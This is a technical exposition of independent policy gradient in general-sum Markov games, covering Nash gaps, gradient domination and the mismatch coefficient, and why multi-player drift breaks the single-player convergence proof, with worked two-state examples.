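# Convergence of independent policy gradient in general-sum Markov games

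## Markov games, independent learners and the Nash gap

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who act at the same time in an environment that their actions change. At each step, every player sees the current state and picks an action. The joint action then determines each player's reward and the probability of each next state. With a single player, the model reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. It reduces to a repeated matrix game if there is only one state. In a general-sum game, the players' rewards need not be related, so their interests may align, conflict, or do some of each.

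Independent policy gradient is one of the simplest ways to learn in a Markov game. Each player shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward, treating the other players as a fixed part of the environment. The goal is to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its policy alone. Researchers have proved that the process reaches one in some classes of game, but there is no such guarantee for general-sum Markov games as a whole.

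### The model

A finite discounted Markov game has n players, a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that depend on the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n), a reward r_i(s, a) for each player i, a discount factor γ below 1, and a distribution ρ over starting states. A stationary policy π_i gives player i's action probabilities as a function of the current state and nothing else. The players randomise separately, so under the joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n) the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Player i's value is its expected discounted reward,

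V_i(π) = E[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … ],

with the starting state s_0 drawn from ρ. Many papers use a game that stops at random instead of a discount. If the game stops with probability 1−γ after every step, the expected undiscounted total is the same number.

The state visitation distribution records where play spends its time, with later steps counting for less:

d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s).

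The state visitation distribution d_π matters because players learn little about states they rarely reach. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021), like much of the literature, assumes that d_π(s) is positive for every state s under every joint policy π.

π_-i denotes the policies of all players except i. A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies if V_i(π_i, π_-i) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_-i) for every player i and every stationary policy π_i′. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that once the other players' stationary policies are fixed, player i faces an ordinary MDP, whose rewards and transitions are averages over the others' actions. The optimal policies of this MDP, called player i's induced MDP, are exactly the best responses to π_-i. A finite discounted MDP always has a stationary optimal policy, so player i cannot gain more from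 a non-stationary policy than from the best stationary one.

### A two-state example

In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed a game small enough to solve by hand. It has two players, two states and a discount factor of γ = 3/4. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has one in state 2.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
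|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium here. Player 2 does best by copying player 1's action, while player 1 does best by doing the opposite of player 2, so one of them always wants to switch. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Player 1 is then indifferent between keeping and sending. Keeping forever from state 1 is worth 1/(1−3/4) = 4 to player 1. When player 2 sends with probability 5/12, state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1, so sending is also worth 3/4 × 16/3 = 4.

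Now suppose that play starts in either state with equal probability and that both players send half the time. Writing V_1(s) for player 1's value from state s,

V_1(1) = ½(1 + ¾V_1(1)) + ½ · ¾V_1(2),

V_1(2) = ½(3 + ¾V_1(2)) + ½ · ¾V_1(1).

The solution is V_1(1) = 3.5 and V_1(2) = 4.5, so player 1's value is 4. For player 2, V_2(1) = 4.5 and V_2(2) = 3.5, and the value is again 4.

### The learning rule

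The parameters that each player adjusts are its action probabilities themselves, a choice known as direct parameterisation. Let g_i(π) be player i's own gradient, the list of partial derivatives of V_i with respect to player i's probabilities only. At the same moment, every player makes the update

π_i ← Proj( π_i + η g_i(π) ),

where η is the step size and Proj returns the nearest valid set of probabilities. The gradient has an explicit form. Its entry for action a_i in state s is d_π(s) Q_i(s, a_i) / (1−γ), where Q_i(s, a_i) is what player i can expect if it takes a_i once in state s and everybody then follows π.

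In the example, when both players send half the time, play spends half its time in each state. For player 1 in state 1, keeping once is worth 1 + ¾ × 3.5 = 3.625 and sending once is worth ¾ × 4.5 = 3.375. The gradient entries are twice these values, 7.25 and 6.75. After projection, player 1's probability of keeping rises by η times half their difference, or η/4. The same calculation holds for player 2 in state 2. With η = 0.4, both players now send with probability 0.4. Player 1 has moved away from its equilibrium probability of 2/3. But player 1 prefers keeping only while player 2 sends with probability above 5/12, and player 2 has now dropped below that, so player 1 will raise its probability of sending at the next step.

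The update leaves a joint policy π unchanged exactly when π is first-order stationary, meaning that no player can improve to first order by changing only their own policy. Formally, g_i(π) · (π_i′ − π_i) ≤ 0 for every player i and every alternative policy π_i′, where g_i(π) is player i's gradient with respect to their own policy.

### What a player observes, and REINFORCE

To compute g_i exactly, player i would need to know the game and the other players' policies. Independent learners usually know much less. In the protocol of Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021), each player sees the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the opponent's action, and can store only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors. Without a limit like this, players could use their moves to help each other reconstruct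 the whole game and then solve it privately, so they would not really be learning independently. Even an agreement that one player will take smaller steps than the other counts as a little coordination, and Daskalakis and colleagues reserve the term "strong independence" for learning without it.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) also rules out communication and shared random numbers, and distinguishes two levels of feedback. Under full feedback, a player learns after each episode the exact value of each of its actions in every state, given the other players' current policies. Under partial feedback, it sees only its own sequence of states, actions and costs.

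With partial feedback, a player must estimate its gradient, usually with REINFORCE. It plays one episode with its current policy and adds up its own rewards. For each action it took, it computes the gradient of the log of that action's probability. With direct parameterisation, this gradient is 1/π_i(a_i | s) in the entry for that action and zero elsewhere. The estimate is the sum of these gradients multiplied by the player's total reward.

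In one episode of the example, player 1 sends, player 2 keeps, and the game then stops. Player 1 has earned 3 and had sent with probability 1/2, so its estimate is 6 for sending and 0 for keeping. This pushes its policy strongly towards sending, although the exact gradient leans slightly towards keeping. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that such noisy estimates are still right on average, and that for rewards between −1 and 1 their variance is at most 24A_i / (κ_i(1−γ)⁴), where A_i is the number of player i's actions and κ_i is the smallest probability it gives to any of them. The bound grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. The common remedy is to play a uniformly random action with some small probability ε, which keeps the variance below a multiple of 1/ε but adds a systematic error proportional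 to ε.

### The per-player gap and the Nash gap

Player i's gap at a joint policy is the most it could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

gap_i(π) = max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(π).

The Nash gap of a joint policy is the most that any player can gain by changing only its own policy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) defines it this way for general-sum games with any number of players. The gap is zero exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, and a joint policy with a gap of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

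Under the earlier joint policy, where both players send half the time, player 1's best response is to always keep. Its value is then 4 from state 1 and 4.8 from state 2, where 4.8 is the solution of V = ½(3 + ¾V) + ½ · 3. The average over the two starting states is 4.4, compared with 4 under the joint policy, so player 1's gap is 0.4. Player 2's best response is also to always keep, with the same gain, so the Nash gap is 0.4.

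Suppose only player 2 makes that switch. Its gap falls to zero because it is now playing a best response. Player 1's value rises to 10, but it could now get 10.5 by sending every time, so its gap is 0.5. The Nash gap is now larger than before the switch, so the pair is further from equilibrium.

### Best iterate, last iterate, average

A learning run produces a sequence of joint policies, and convergence theorems differ in which of these policies they cover. A last-iterate guarantee concerns the policy that the players hold at the end. Giannou and colleagues prove such guarantees and argue that they matter most where agents learn on the fly, since those agents bear the consequences of whatever policy they are currently playing. A best-iterate guarantee means only that some policy in the sequence had a small Nash gap. It is much weaker in practice than it may sound, because a player who sees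 only its own rewards cannot tell which policy that was.

Some results bound the average Nash gap over the run, which guarantees more than a bound on the smallest gap but less than a bound on the final one. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) proves a bound of this kind whose main term shrinks like 1/√T over T updates, with further terms for sampling and exploration error. If the average is at most ε, at least half of the policies have a gap of at most 2ε, but the gap can still be large for occasional stretches, including at the end of the run.

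Averaging the policies is different from averaging their Nash gaps. In two-player zero-sum matrix games, gradient play with equal step sizes can cycle forever while the time-average of the strategies approaches equilibrium. The proof relies on values being linear in each player's strategy, a property Markov games lack. If player 2 in the example always keeps, player 1 earns 8 by always keeping and 10.5 by always sending. Sending half the time earns it 10, whereas linearity would give 9.25. The players could instead draw one past joint policy at random and each play their part of it, but the shared draw correlates their behaviour. The natural target is then a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

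### From Shapley to the open problem

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games had two players with opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and some chance of stopping at every step. He proved that both players have optimal stationary strategies. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi used a fixed-point argument to show that stationary equilibria also exist in discounted general-sum games, but their argument does not show how players who learn separately would find one.

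Anne Condon gave early evidence in 1990 that independent learners might not converge. She studied simple stochastic games, zero-sum games in which one player moves in each state and rewards arise only in certain final states. According to Daskalakis and colleagues' summary of her results, play can cycle when both players independently run policy iteration (evaluating a policy and then improving it state by state), and also when both switch to a best response in every round. This happens even if each player knows the exact value of its actions against the opponent's current policy, so noisy estimates are not the cause. *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2015) explains that simultaneous best responses are not guaranteed to produce a better pair of strategies, because each player responds to a strategy that the opponent has just dropped. Condon found that play did converge when one player ran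 policy iteration and the other computed a best response each time.

The two-state game has the same kind of cycle in a general-sum setting. If both players start by keeping and simultaneously update to their best responses each round, player 1 switches to sending, then player 2 does, then player 1 goes back to keeping, then player 2 does. After four rounds, both are keeping again.

Gradient steps are smaller and smoother than these jumps, which may help them converge but doesn't prove that they do. At NeurIPS 2020, Daskalakis and colleagues described global convergence of independent policy gradient as an important open problem, citing the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They knew of no earlier result of that kind for any independent protocol, even in general two-player zero-sum Markov games, and their own theorem for that case requires one player to learn much more slowly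 than the other. Six years later, Yorulmaz and colleagues still describe the link between independent learning and equilibrium as much less well understood in Markov games than in matrix games.

Any proof that independent policy gradient reaches a Nash equilibrium has to show that the Nash gap shrinks, but each player follows only its own gradient. This raises the questions of whether a player that can barely improve by following its gradient also has a small gap, and whether the gradients become small when all players update at once.

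## How a player's own gradient bounds its gap

As long as the other players keep their policies fixed, player i's own gradient bounds its gap. Most functions have no such bound, since the gradient can also be small at a low local maximum or on a plateau. Concavity would guarantee that a local maximum is a global one, but *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the value need not be a concave function of the policy, even with a single player. The proof of the bound instead treats player i as the only player in its induced MDP.

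### The induced MDP

With the others' stationary policies π_-i fixed, the averaged rewards and transition probabilities of player i's induced MDP are

r̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i | s) r_i(s, a_i, a_-i),

P̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a_-i).

The averaging preserves player i's expected reward. The other players' choices depend only on the current state, and they randomise independently of player i, so the probability of each next state depends only on s and a_i. In the two-state game, if player 2 sends half the time, state 2 of player 1's induced MDP gives an average reward of 1.5 and leads to each state with equal probability. State 1 is unchanged because player 2 has no choice there.

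*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the action values Q_i satisfy the ordinary single-player Bellman equation with these averages:

Q_i(s, a_i) = r̄_i(s, a_i) + γ Σ_{s′} P̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) Σ_{a_i′} π_i(a_i′ | s′) Q_i(s′, a_i′).

Player i can therefore evaluate its policy with any standard single-player method, but only while the other players keep their policies fixed. Transitions it recorded against their earlier policies come from a different MDP, so it can't simply reuse them.

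### The gradient formula

The gradient entry d_π(s) Q_i(s, a_i) / (1−γ) can be derived by changing the policy slightly. If the probability of a_i in s rises by a small δ, being in s at step t adds γ^t δ Q_i(s, a_i) to player i's value, to first order. Weighting this by the probability of being in s at step t and summing over t gives a total change of δ Q_i(s, a_i) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s). The sum equals d_π(s)/(1−γ), so dividing the total change by δ gives the gradient entry.

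The other players' policies affect both factors because they help determine an action's value and how often the state is visited. If a state is rarely visited, the gradient there is small, even if a better action would gain a lot.

Player i's action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so player i can only shift probability between actions in the same state. These changes sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every Q_i(s, ·) doesn't change their effect. The natural choice is V_i(s), player i's value from state s, which gives the advantage of an action, A_i(s, a_i) = Q_i(s, a_i) − V_i(s). The advantages in each state average to zero under player i's current policy.

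The gain that player i's gradient predicts is

G_i(π) = max over π̄_i of g_i(π) · (π̄_i − π_i).

G_i(π) is how much player i could gain if its value were linear in its own policy. A joint policy is first-order stationary exactly when G_i(π) = 0 for every player. The gradient need not be zero at such a policy. At the mixed equilibrium of the two-state game, player 1's gradient entries for keeping and sending are positive but equal, so it gains nothing by shifting probability between the two actions.

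### Gradient domination, line by line

Let player i switch to some policy π_i′ while the others keep π_-i, and write π′ for the new joint policy. Gradient domination is the inequality

V_i(π′) − V_i(π) ≤ C · G_i(π), where C = max over s of d_π′(s) / d_π(s).

When π_i′ is a best response, the left side is player i's gap and C is the mismatch coefficient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves the single-player case, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* extends the proof to games.

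The first line is an exact identity, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

V_i(π′) − V_i(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d_π′(s) Σ_{a_i} π_i′(a_i | s) A_i(s, a_i).

To see why the lemma holds, suppose player i follows π_i′ for the first k steps and π_i from then on. Following π_i′ for one more step changes the value by γ^k times the expected advantage of the action at step k, in the state reached under π′. Summing these changes over all k gives the lemma, with the old joint policy's advantages weighted by the new joint policy's visitation frequencies.

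Next, replace the deviation in each state by the best single action there. An average of advantages can't exceed the largest, so

V_i(π′) − V_i(π) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d_π′(s) max_{a_i} A_i(s, a_i).

Each of these maxima is at least zero, because the advantages average to zero under π_i.

The third line changes the visitation distribution. Multiply and divide each term by d_π(s), then replace every ratio d_π′(s)/d_π(s) by the largest one, C. This is only valid because no term is negative. It gives

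V_i(π′) − V_i(π) ≤ C · (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d_π(s) max_{a_i} A_i(s, a_i).

The expression after C is exactly G_i(π), because player i maximises g_i(π) · (π̄_i − π_i) by putting all its probability on the best action in each state. Player i can do this in every state at once, since its choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the others, and this completes the proof.

In the two-state game, when both players send half the time, player 1's best response is to always keep. Its gradient predicts a gain of ½ × 7.25 − ½ × 6.75 = 0.25 from switching to this response. The switch raises the share of time in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the mismatch coefficient is 1.6. The bound is 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is exactly player 1's gap.

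The bound is not always this close to the true gap. If player 2 always keeps while player 1 still sends half the time, the predicted gain is 0.8 and the coefficient is about 1.09, which gives a bound of 0.875, while the true gap is 0.5. Player 1's best response makes state 1, the only state where player 1 has a choice, less frequent. The coefficient comes from state 2, where player 1 has nothing to gain.

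### Stationary policies are Nash equilibria

If every state has positive visitation under every joint policy, the first-order stationary policies are exactly the Nash equilibria in stationary policies. In any differentiable game, a Nash equilibrium is first-order stationary, because if player i's value had a positive slope in some direction, a small enough step that way would raise it. The converse requires gradient domination. At a first-order stationary policy, G_i(π) = 0 for every player and the coefficient is finite, so every gap is zero.

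The equivalence between stationary policies and Nash equilibria also holds approximately. If every player's predicted gain is at most ε, the Nash gap is at most Cε, where C is now an upper bound on all the players' coefficients. This equivalence is unusual. *Gradient play in stochastic games* cites work by Mazumdar and colleagues on general continuous games, where gradient dynamics can have stationary points, and even local maxima, that are not Nash equilibria. The equivalence also means that finding a stationary policy must be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

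The proof also shows that if G_i(π) is zero, player i's policy is a best response from every state, not just for one starting distribution. This is because G_i(π) is a weighted sum of non-negative terms, one for each state, and every weight is positive. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, so player i has no better action in any state. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* shows the same for a broader class of games, where an equilibrium for one starting distribution that covers every state is also an equilibrium from each single state. This stronger property is called a Markov perfect equilibrium.

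### How large the constant can be

In a single-player problem, each policy is compared with the same optimal policy, so the numerator of the mismatch coefficient is fixed. In a game, player i's best response and the state visitation it induces depend on the other players' policies, so an inequality with one constant for the whole learning run must allow for the worst case over those policies.

A general bound comes from the first step of play alone. That step contributes (1−γ)ρ(s) to d_π(s), whatever anybody does afterwards, and no state can take up more than all of the time. So

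C ≤ 1 / ((1−γ) · min over s of ρ(s)).

If the starting distribution gives every state probability at least 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000. For this bound alone to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, player i's predicted gain must be at most 0.0001. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 10,000.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* describes this bound as loose, and in many games it will be, but a small game can nearly attain it.

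Suppose a game has two states, a hall and a vault, with γ = 0.9. Play starts in the hall with probability 0.99 and in the vault with probability 0.01. In the hall, player 1 tries the left or the right door while player 2 unlocks one of them. If player 1 tries the unlocked door, play moves to the vault. Otherwise it stays in the hall. In the vault, only player 1 has a choice. Working gives player 1 a reward of 1 and keeps play in the vault, while idling gives no reward and sends play back to the hall. Player 1 gets no reward in the hall.

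Player 1's current policy is to try the left door and to idle in the vault, so its value is zero. Its best response is to try whichever door player 2 unlocks and then to work forever. This is worth 9 from the hall and 10 from the vault, or 9.01 on average. Player 1's gap is therefore 9.01 whichever door player 2 unlocks, but its gradient is very different in the two cases:

| Door that player 2 always unlocks | Share of time in the vault | Predicted gain | Player 1's gap | Mismatch coefficient |
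|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 901 |
| Left | 0.474 | 4.74 | 9.01 | 1.9 |

When player 2 unlocks the right door, player 1 almost never reaches the vault, so there is hardly any gradient towards working. There is no gradient towards trying the right door, because the vault is worth nothing to a player that idles there. Player 1 has to change both behaviours to gain much. With a step size of 0.1, its first update raises its probability of working from zero to 0.0005.

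If play always started in the hall, the vault would have zero visitation and the predicted gain would be zero, even though the gap would be 9. If player 2's rewards were also all zero, the pair of policies would be first-order stationary without being a Nash equilibrium. The equivalence therefore needs every state to have positive visitation.

The effect can be far more severe with more states. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* studies a chain of H + 2 states with a single reward at the far end and four actions in each state, only one of which leads forward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for large enough H. For H = 1,000 this bound is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the gap is at least 125. Many higher derivatives are tiny too, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions have little curvature to use.

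These gradients are exact, so better sampling wouldn't help. But algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the chain in polynomial time, and the failure is specific to methods that treat a small gradient as evidence that the policy is good.

### Minimax and all-policies coefficients

Papers differ in how much they assume about visitation. *Gradient play in stochastic games* and Giannou and colleagues take the largest visitation ratio over all pairs of joint policies. This is simple, but it includes policies that no sensible player would choose. Daskalakis and colleagues instead define a minimax mismatch coefficient for two players, which only considers pairs in which at least one player is best-responding:

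C_G = max { max over π_2 of min over π_1 ∈ BR(π_2) of ‖d_π/ρ‖_∞ , the same with the players exchanged }.

Here BR(π_2) is the set of player 1's best responses to π_2, and ‖d_π/ρ‖_∞ is the largest ratio between a state's visitation and its starting probability. All best responses have the same value, so the proof can use the one with the smallest ratio, which gives the minimum in the bound. Since d_π(s) is at least (1−γ)ρ(s), dividing C_G by 1−γ gives a constant that works for both players at every joint policy.

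Daskalakis and colleagues use a five-state game to separate the two versions. In state 1, each player picks 0 or 1, and the four combinations lead to states 2, 3, 4 and 5. Player 1 receives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in those states, and player 2 loses the same amounts. Play then returns to state 1 unless the game stops. Player 1 always does better with action 1 and player 2 with action 0. They reach state 3 only if both choose the wrong action at once. The starting distribution gives state 3 probability zero and each of the other states probability 1/4.

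Some joint policies visit state 3, so the all-policies coefficient is infinite. But play never reaches that state if either player is best-responding, and the minimax coefficient is at most 4. If the starting distribution covers every state, both coefficients are finite and differ only in size.

The random exploration that limits REINFORCE's variance adds another error to the bound, because a player that must explore with probability ε can't play its best response exactly. In the version of the inequality that Daskalakis and colleagues prove, and later apply to both players in a zero-sum game, this error adds 2ε/(1−γ)³ to the predicted gain, and the coefficient then multiplies the sum. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the extra term is 2 before multiplication, in a game whose values can only range from −10 to 10.

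### What the inequality does not give

In a single-player problem, gradient domination means that a stationary policy is globally optimal. In a game, it means only that no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise states that stationary policies are Nash equilibria but need not be globally optimal.

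A Nash gap of zero does not guarantee the highest total reward, even when the players share the same reward. In one experiment in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, two players repeatedly choose between two networks and earn a shared reward only when they are in the same one. The reward is higher in network 1. The game has 13 strict equilibria, in which any player that deviates alone is worse off. From random starting policies, gradient play settled at different equilibria with different total rewards, although the Nash gap fell to zero each time. Both players would have to change their policies together to leave a poor equilibrium.

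A central controller that chose the joint action would avoid this problem. It would face a single MDP with a single reward, and gradient domination would then lead it to the best joint policy. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

The inequality also depends on direct parameterisation. Many practical systems use softmax parameters instead, where each action has an unrestricted score θ_i(s, a_i) and its probability is proportional to exp(θ_i(s, a_i)). The gradient entry for a score is

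d_π(s) π_i(a_i | s) A_i(s, a_i) / (1−γ).

The new factor is π_i(a_i | s), the action's current probability. If player i uses an excellent action one time in a million, the gradient towards it is a million times smaller than it would be without this factor. Almost any nearly deterministic policy has a gradient close to zero, so a small softmax gradient does not imply a small gap.

Softmax learning can still converge, but the proof needs a different argument. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that a single softmax learner with exact gradients converges to the optimal value if the starting distribution covers every state and the step size is small enough. The proof gives no rate, and the paper conjectures that convergence can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

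Adding a penalty that grows as any action's probability approaches zero restores a usable bound. If the penalised gradient is small enough relative to the penalty's weight λ, the gap is at most 2λ/(1−γ) times the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state visitation distribution to the starting distribution. The same bound holds for player i in the MDP induced by fixing the other players' policies.

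Restricted policy classes are a bigger problem, because the last step of the proof lets player i pick the best action in each state separately. A neural network that shares parameters across states may be unable to do this. Suppose that a player chooses left or right twice in a row, earns 1 for two rights and 0.6 for two lefts, and has to use the same probability p of going right both times. Its expected reward is p² + 0.6(1−p)². At p = 0 the slope is −1.2, so gradient steps leave the player there with 0.6, even though p = 1 would earn it 1. The policy is stationary but not the best in its class, so no finite constant makes the inequality hold. Even the best policy in a restricted class may fall well short of a true best response.

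### General utilities and a short existence proof

So far each player's objective has been a sum of rewards, but some goals do not have this form, such as spreading time evenly over the states or matching an expert's behaviour. These goals depend on the player's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. An ordinary value is linear in this measure, but the goal of spreading time evenly is nonlinear.

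Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games in 2025 to cover goals of this kind, with utilities that are concave in the player's own occupancy measure. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) then gave policy gradient methods that find approximate equilibria for two players with opposed interests. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proved gradient domination for any number of general-sum players in general-utility Markov games, where each player's utility may depend on everyone's occupancy measures as long as it is jointly concave in them.

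The proof reduces the problem to one with ordinary rewards. A concave function lies below its tangent, so the gain from a deviation is at most the gain along the tangent. The tangent is linear in the occupancy measures, so its slopes can serve as rewards. With these pseudo-rewards and the others' policies fixed, player i faces an ordinary induced MDP, so the single-player inequality applies and completes the proof. The constant in the bound is a version of the minimax coefficient.

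Joint concavity excludes some natural goals, such as the product of two players' occupancies. The learning rule is also less independent than in ordinary Markov games, where players don't need to communicate. A player whose utility depends on the others' occupancy measures can't compute its own gradient without them, so the paper's algorithm has players broadcast their estimates.

The inequality also gives a short proof that equilibria exist. The projected gradient update is continuous and maps the set of joint policies, which is compact and convex, into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Any fixed point of the update is first-order stationary, and by gradient domination it is a Nash equilibrium.

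For ordinary Markov games, this gives a new proof of Fink's existence result. Fink applied Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to a map whose outputs are sets of best responses. The theorem requires those sets to be convex, and with general utilities they need not be. Gemp and colleagues had addressed this by using a more general theorem of Debreu's, while Barakat and colleagues don't use best-response sets at all.

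Brouwer's theorem does not imply that repeating the update leads to the fixed point. For example, a quarter-turn of a disc leaves the centre where it is, but repeating the turn never brings any other point closer to the centre.

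## Why the single-player convergence proof breaks when everyone learns

A player with a small gradient also has a small gap, so a convergence proof only has to show that the gradients become small. The proof is short for a single player, but it fails in a game because the other players' updates also change that player's value.

### The single-player proof

The proof requires a smooth value function, meaning one whose gradient changes by at most β times the distance the policy moves. For rewards between 0 and 1, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves this with β = 2γA/(1−γ)³, where A is the number of actions. Without a discount, the value may jump at the edge of the set of policies, so *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) keeps the policies a small distance inside that edge.

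Let π be the current policy, g its gradient and π⁺ the next policy. Smoothness gives

V(π⁺) − V(π) ≥ g · (π⁺ − π) − (β/2) ‖π⁺ − π‖².

Because π⁺ is the valid policy nearest to π + ηg, the term g · (π⁺ − π) is at least ‖π⁺ − π‖²/η. If η is at most 1/β, the subtracted term can cancel no more than half of that, so

V(π⁺) − V(π) ≥ ‖π⁺ − π‖² / (2η).

Every step therefore raises the value by at least its squared length over 2η. But the value always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the rises can't add up to more than 1/(1−γ). Let h_t be the length of step t divided by η. This is the length of the effective gradient, the part of the gradient that survives the projection. Summing over T steps gives

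(1/T) Σ_t h_t² ≤ 2 / ((1−γ)ηT).

The right side falls like 1/T, so at least one step must have a small effective gradient. The policy after that step has a predicted gain of at most 4√S · h_t, where S is the number of states, and gradient domination turns this into a bound on the gap.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that some policy comes within ε of the optimum after about 64γSA·C² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²) steps, where C is the largest ratio between an optimal policy's visitation of a state and that state's starting probability. Even with two states and two actions, this is about 79 million times C² steps when γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.1. Still, the guaranteed error goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

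The theorem covers the best policy of the run, which a single player can easily find by estimating each policy's value from the episodes it has already played. If its gradients are exact, the value never falls, so the last policy has the highest value when measured from the starting distribution used in training.

### The same sum for one player in a game

Suppose now that all players update at once, from π to π⁺. Player i's value changes by

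V_i(π⁺) − V_i(π) = [V_i(π_i⁺, π_-i) − V_i(π)] + [V_i(π⁺) − V_i(π_i⁺, π_-i)].

The first bracket is player i's own improvement. The other players' policies are fixed here, so player i is in its induced MDP, and the single-player argument gives an improvement of at least ‖π_i⁺ − π_i‖²/(2η). The second bracket is the drift, the change that the other players' updates cause. It can have either sign because the others choose their steps to raise their own rewards.

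In the two-state game, the first update lowers each player's probability of sending from 0.5 to 0.4, which shows how large the drift can be.

| | Value before | Value after own update only | Value after both updates | Own improvement | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4 | 4.054 | 4.8 | +0.054 | +0.746 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 4.054 | 3.6 | +0.054 | −0.454 |

Each player gains 0.054 from its own step, but its value also depends on the other player's step. Player 1 earns 3 whenever player 2 keeps, and player 2 now keeps more often. Player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 sends, and player 1 now sends less often, so player 2 ends up with a lower value than before even though it followed its gradient exactly.

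To bound the drift in general, let L be the fastest rate at which any player's value can change with any one player's policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient formula shows that L = √A/(1−γ)² is large enough, where A is now the largest number of actions any player has. The drift is then at most L times the sum of the other players' step lengths. Writing h_{i,t} for player i's effective gradient at step t and summing as before,

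(1/T) Σ_t h_{i,t}² ≤ 2 / ((1−γ)ηT) + (2L/T) Σ_t Σ_{j≠i} h_{j,t}.

If the other players' gradients become small, so must player i's. But the proof that theirs become small would need the same fact about player i, so the argument is circular. Without it, all that is known about the others is that h_{j,t} is at most L, because no gradient is longer than L and projection can't lengthen a step. For n players this gives

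(1/T) Σ_t h_{i,t}² ≤ 2 / ((1−γ)ηT) + 2(n−1)L².

As T grows, the bound tends to 2(n−1)L² rather than zero. This limit is uninformative because player i's squared gradient is always at most L².

Reducing the step size η doesn't help. Player i's guaranteed improvement is quadratic in its own step, with a factor of 1/(2η), while the drift is linear in the other players' steps. Every step is η times an effective gradient, so both terms are proportional to η, which cancels when they are compared.

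Unequal step sizes change the constant. With two players, player 1's constant becomes 2L²η_2/η_1, which is small if player 2 learns much more slowly. Player 2's constant becomes 2L²η_1/η_2, which is then larger than with equal step sizes, so the slow player needs a separate argument. In the zero-sum theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, the fast player stays close to a best response and the slow player improves against that response.

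The harm from this drift depends on how closely the players' interests align. Suppose two players' policies are in the interior of the policy set, and let h_1 and h_2 be the lengths of their gradients. If they have the same reward, one update changes their shared value by η(h_1² + h_2²) to first order, so both players' steps help. Moving together also adds a cross term of order η² beyond the players' separate effects. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bounds this term in two ways, each giving a different convergence rate. If the rewards are exactly opposed, player 1's value instead changes by η(h_1² − h_2²) to first order. This change is zero whenever the gradients are equally long, however long they are, so bounded values do not limit the gradients.

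For a single player, gradient steps find a stationary point of any smooth function, so the proof could use general optimisation theory for this step. Daskalakis and colleagues knew of no comparable general theorem for two opposed players under gradient domination, even one without a convergence rate.

### Where the drift comes from

The other players affect both factors of player i's gradient, the action values Q_i(s, a_i) and the visitation d_π(s).

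A change in the action values can reverse a player's preference between actions, as it does for player 1 in the two-state game when player 2's probability of sending crosses 5/12. Players can reverse one another's preferences in this way even if none of them can affect another's state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies games in which each player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect, and the players interact only through their rewards. Simultaneous policy iteration may still cycle in these games, although a smoothed version converges if the game has a potential function.

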